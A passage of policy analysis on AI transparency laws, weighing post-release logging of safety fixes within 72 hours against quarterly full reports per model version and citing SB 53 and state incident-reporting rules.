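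The objection about safety fixes is strong against rules that require approval or full testing before release, but much weaker against a duty to record a change afterwards. A law could let a company release a fix immediately and log it within 72 hours, the time that New York and Illinois allow for reporting incidents. If a company went back to a version it had already assessed, the law could require only a log entry. The state laws already let developers redact details that would endanger public safety.

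The number of reports is a harder problem, since few people would read 1,750 full reports a year. A more useful rule might require a short public entry for each version and a full report every three months, or sooner if the model has changed too much since the last full report. SB 53 already uses a three-month schedule for confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. Even with a full report every three months, about 440 checkpoints could reach users between reports.
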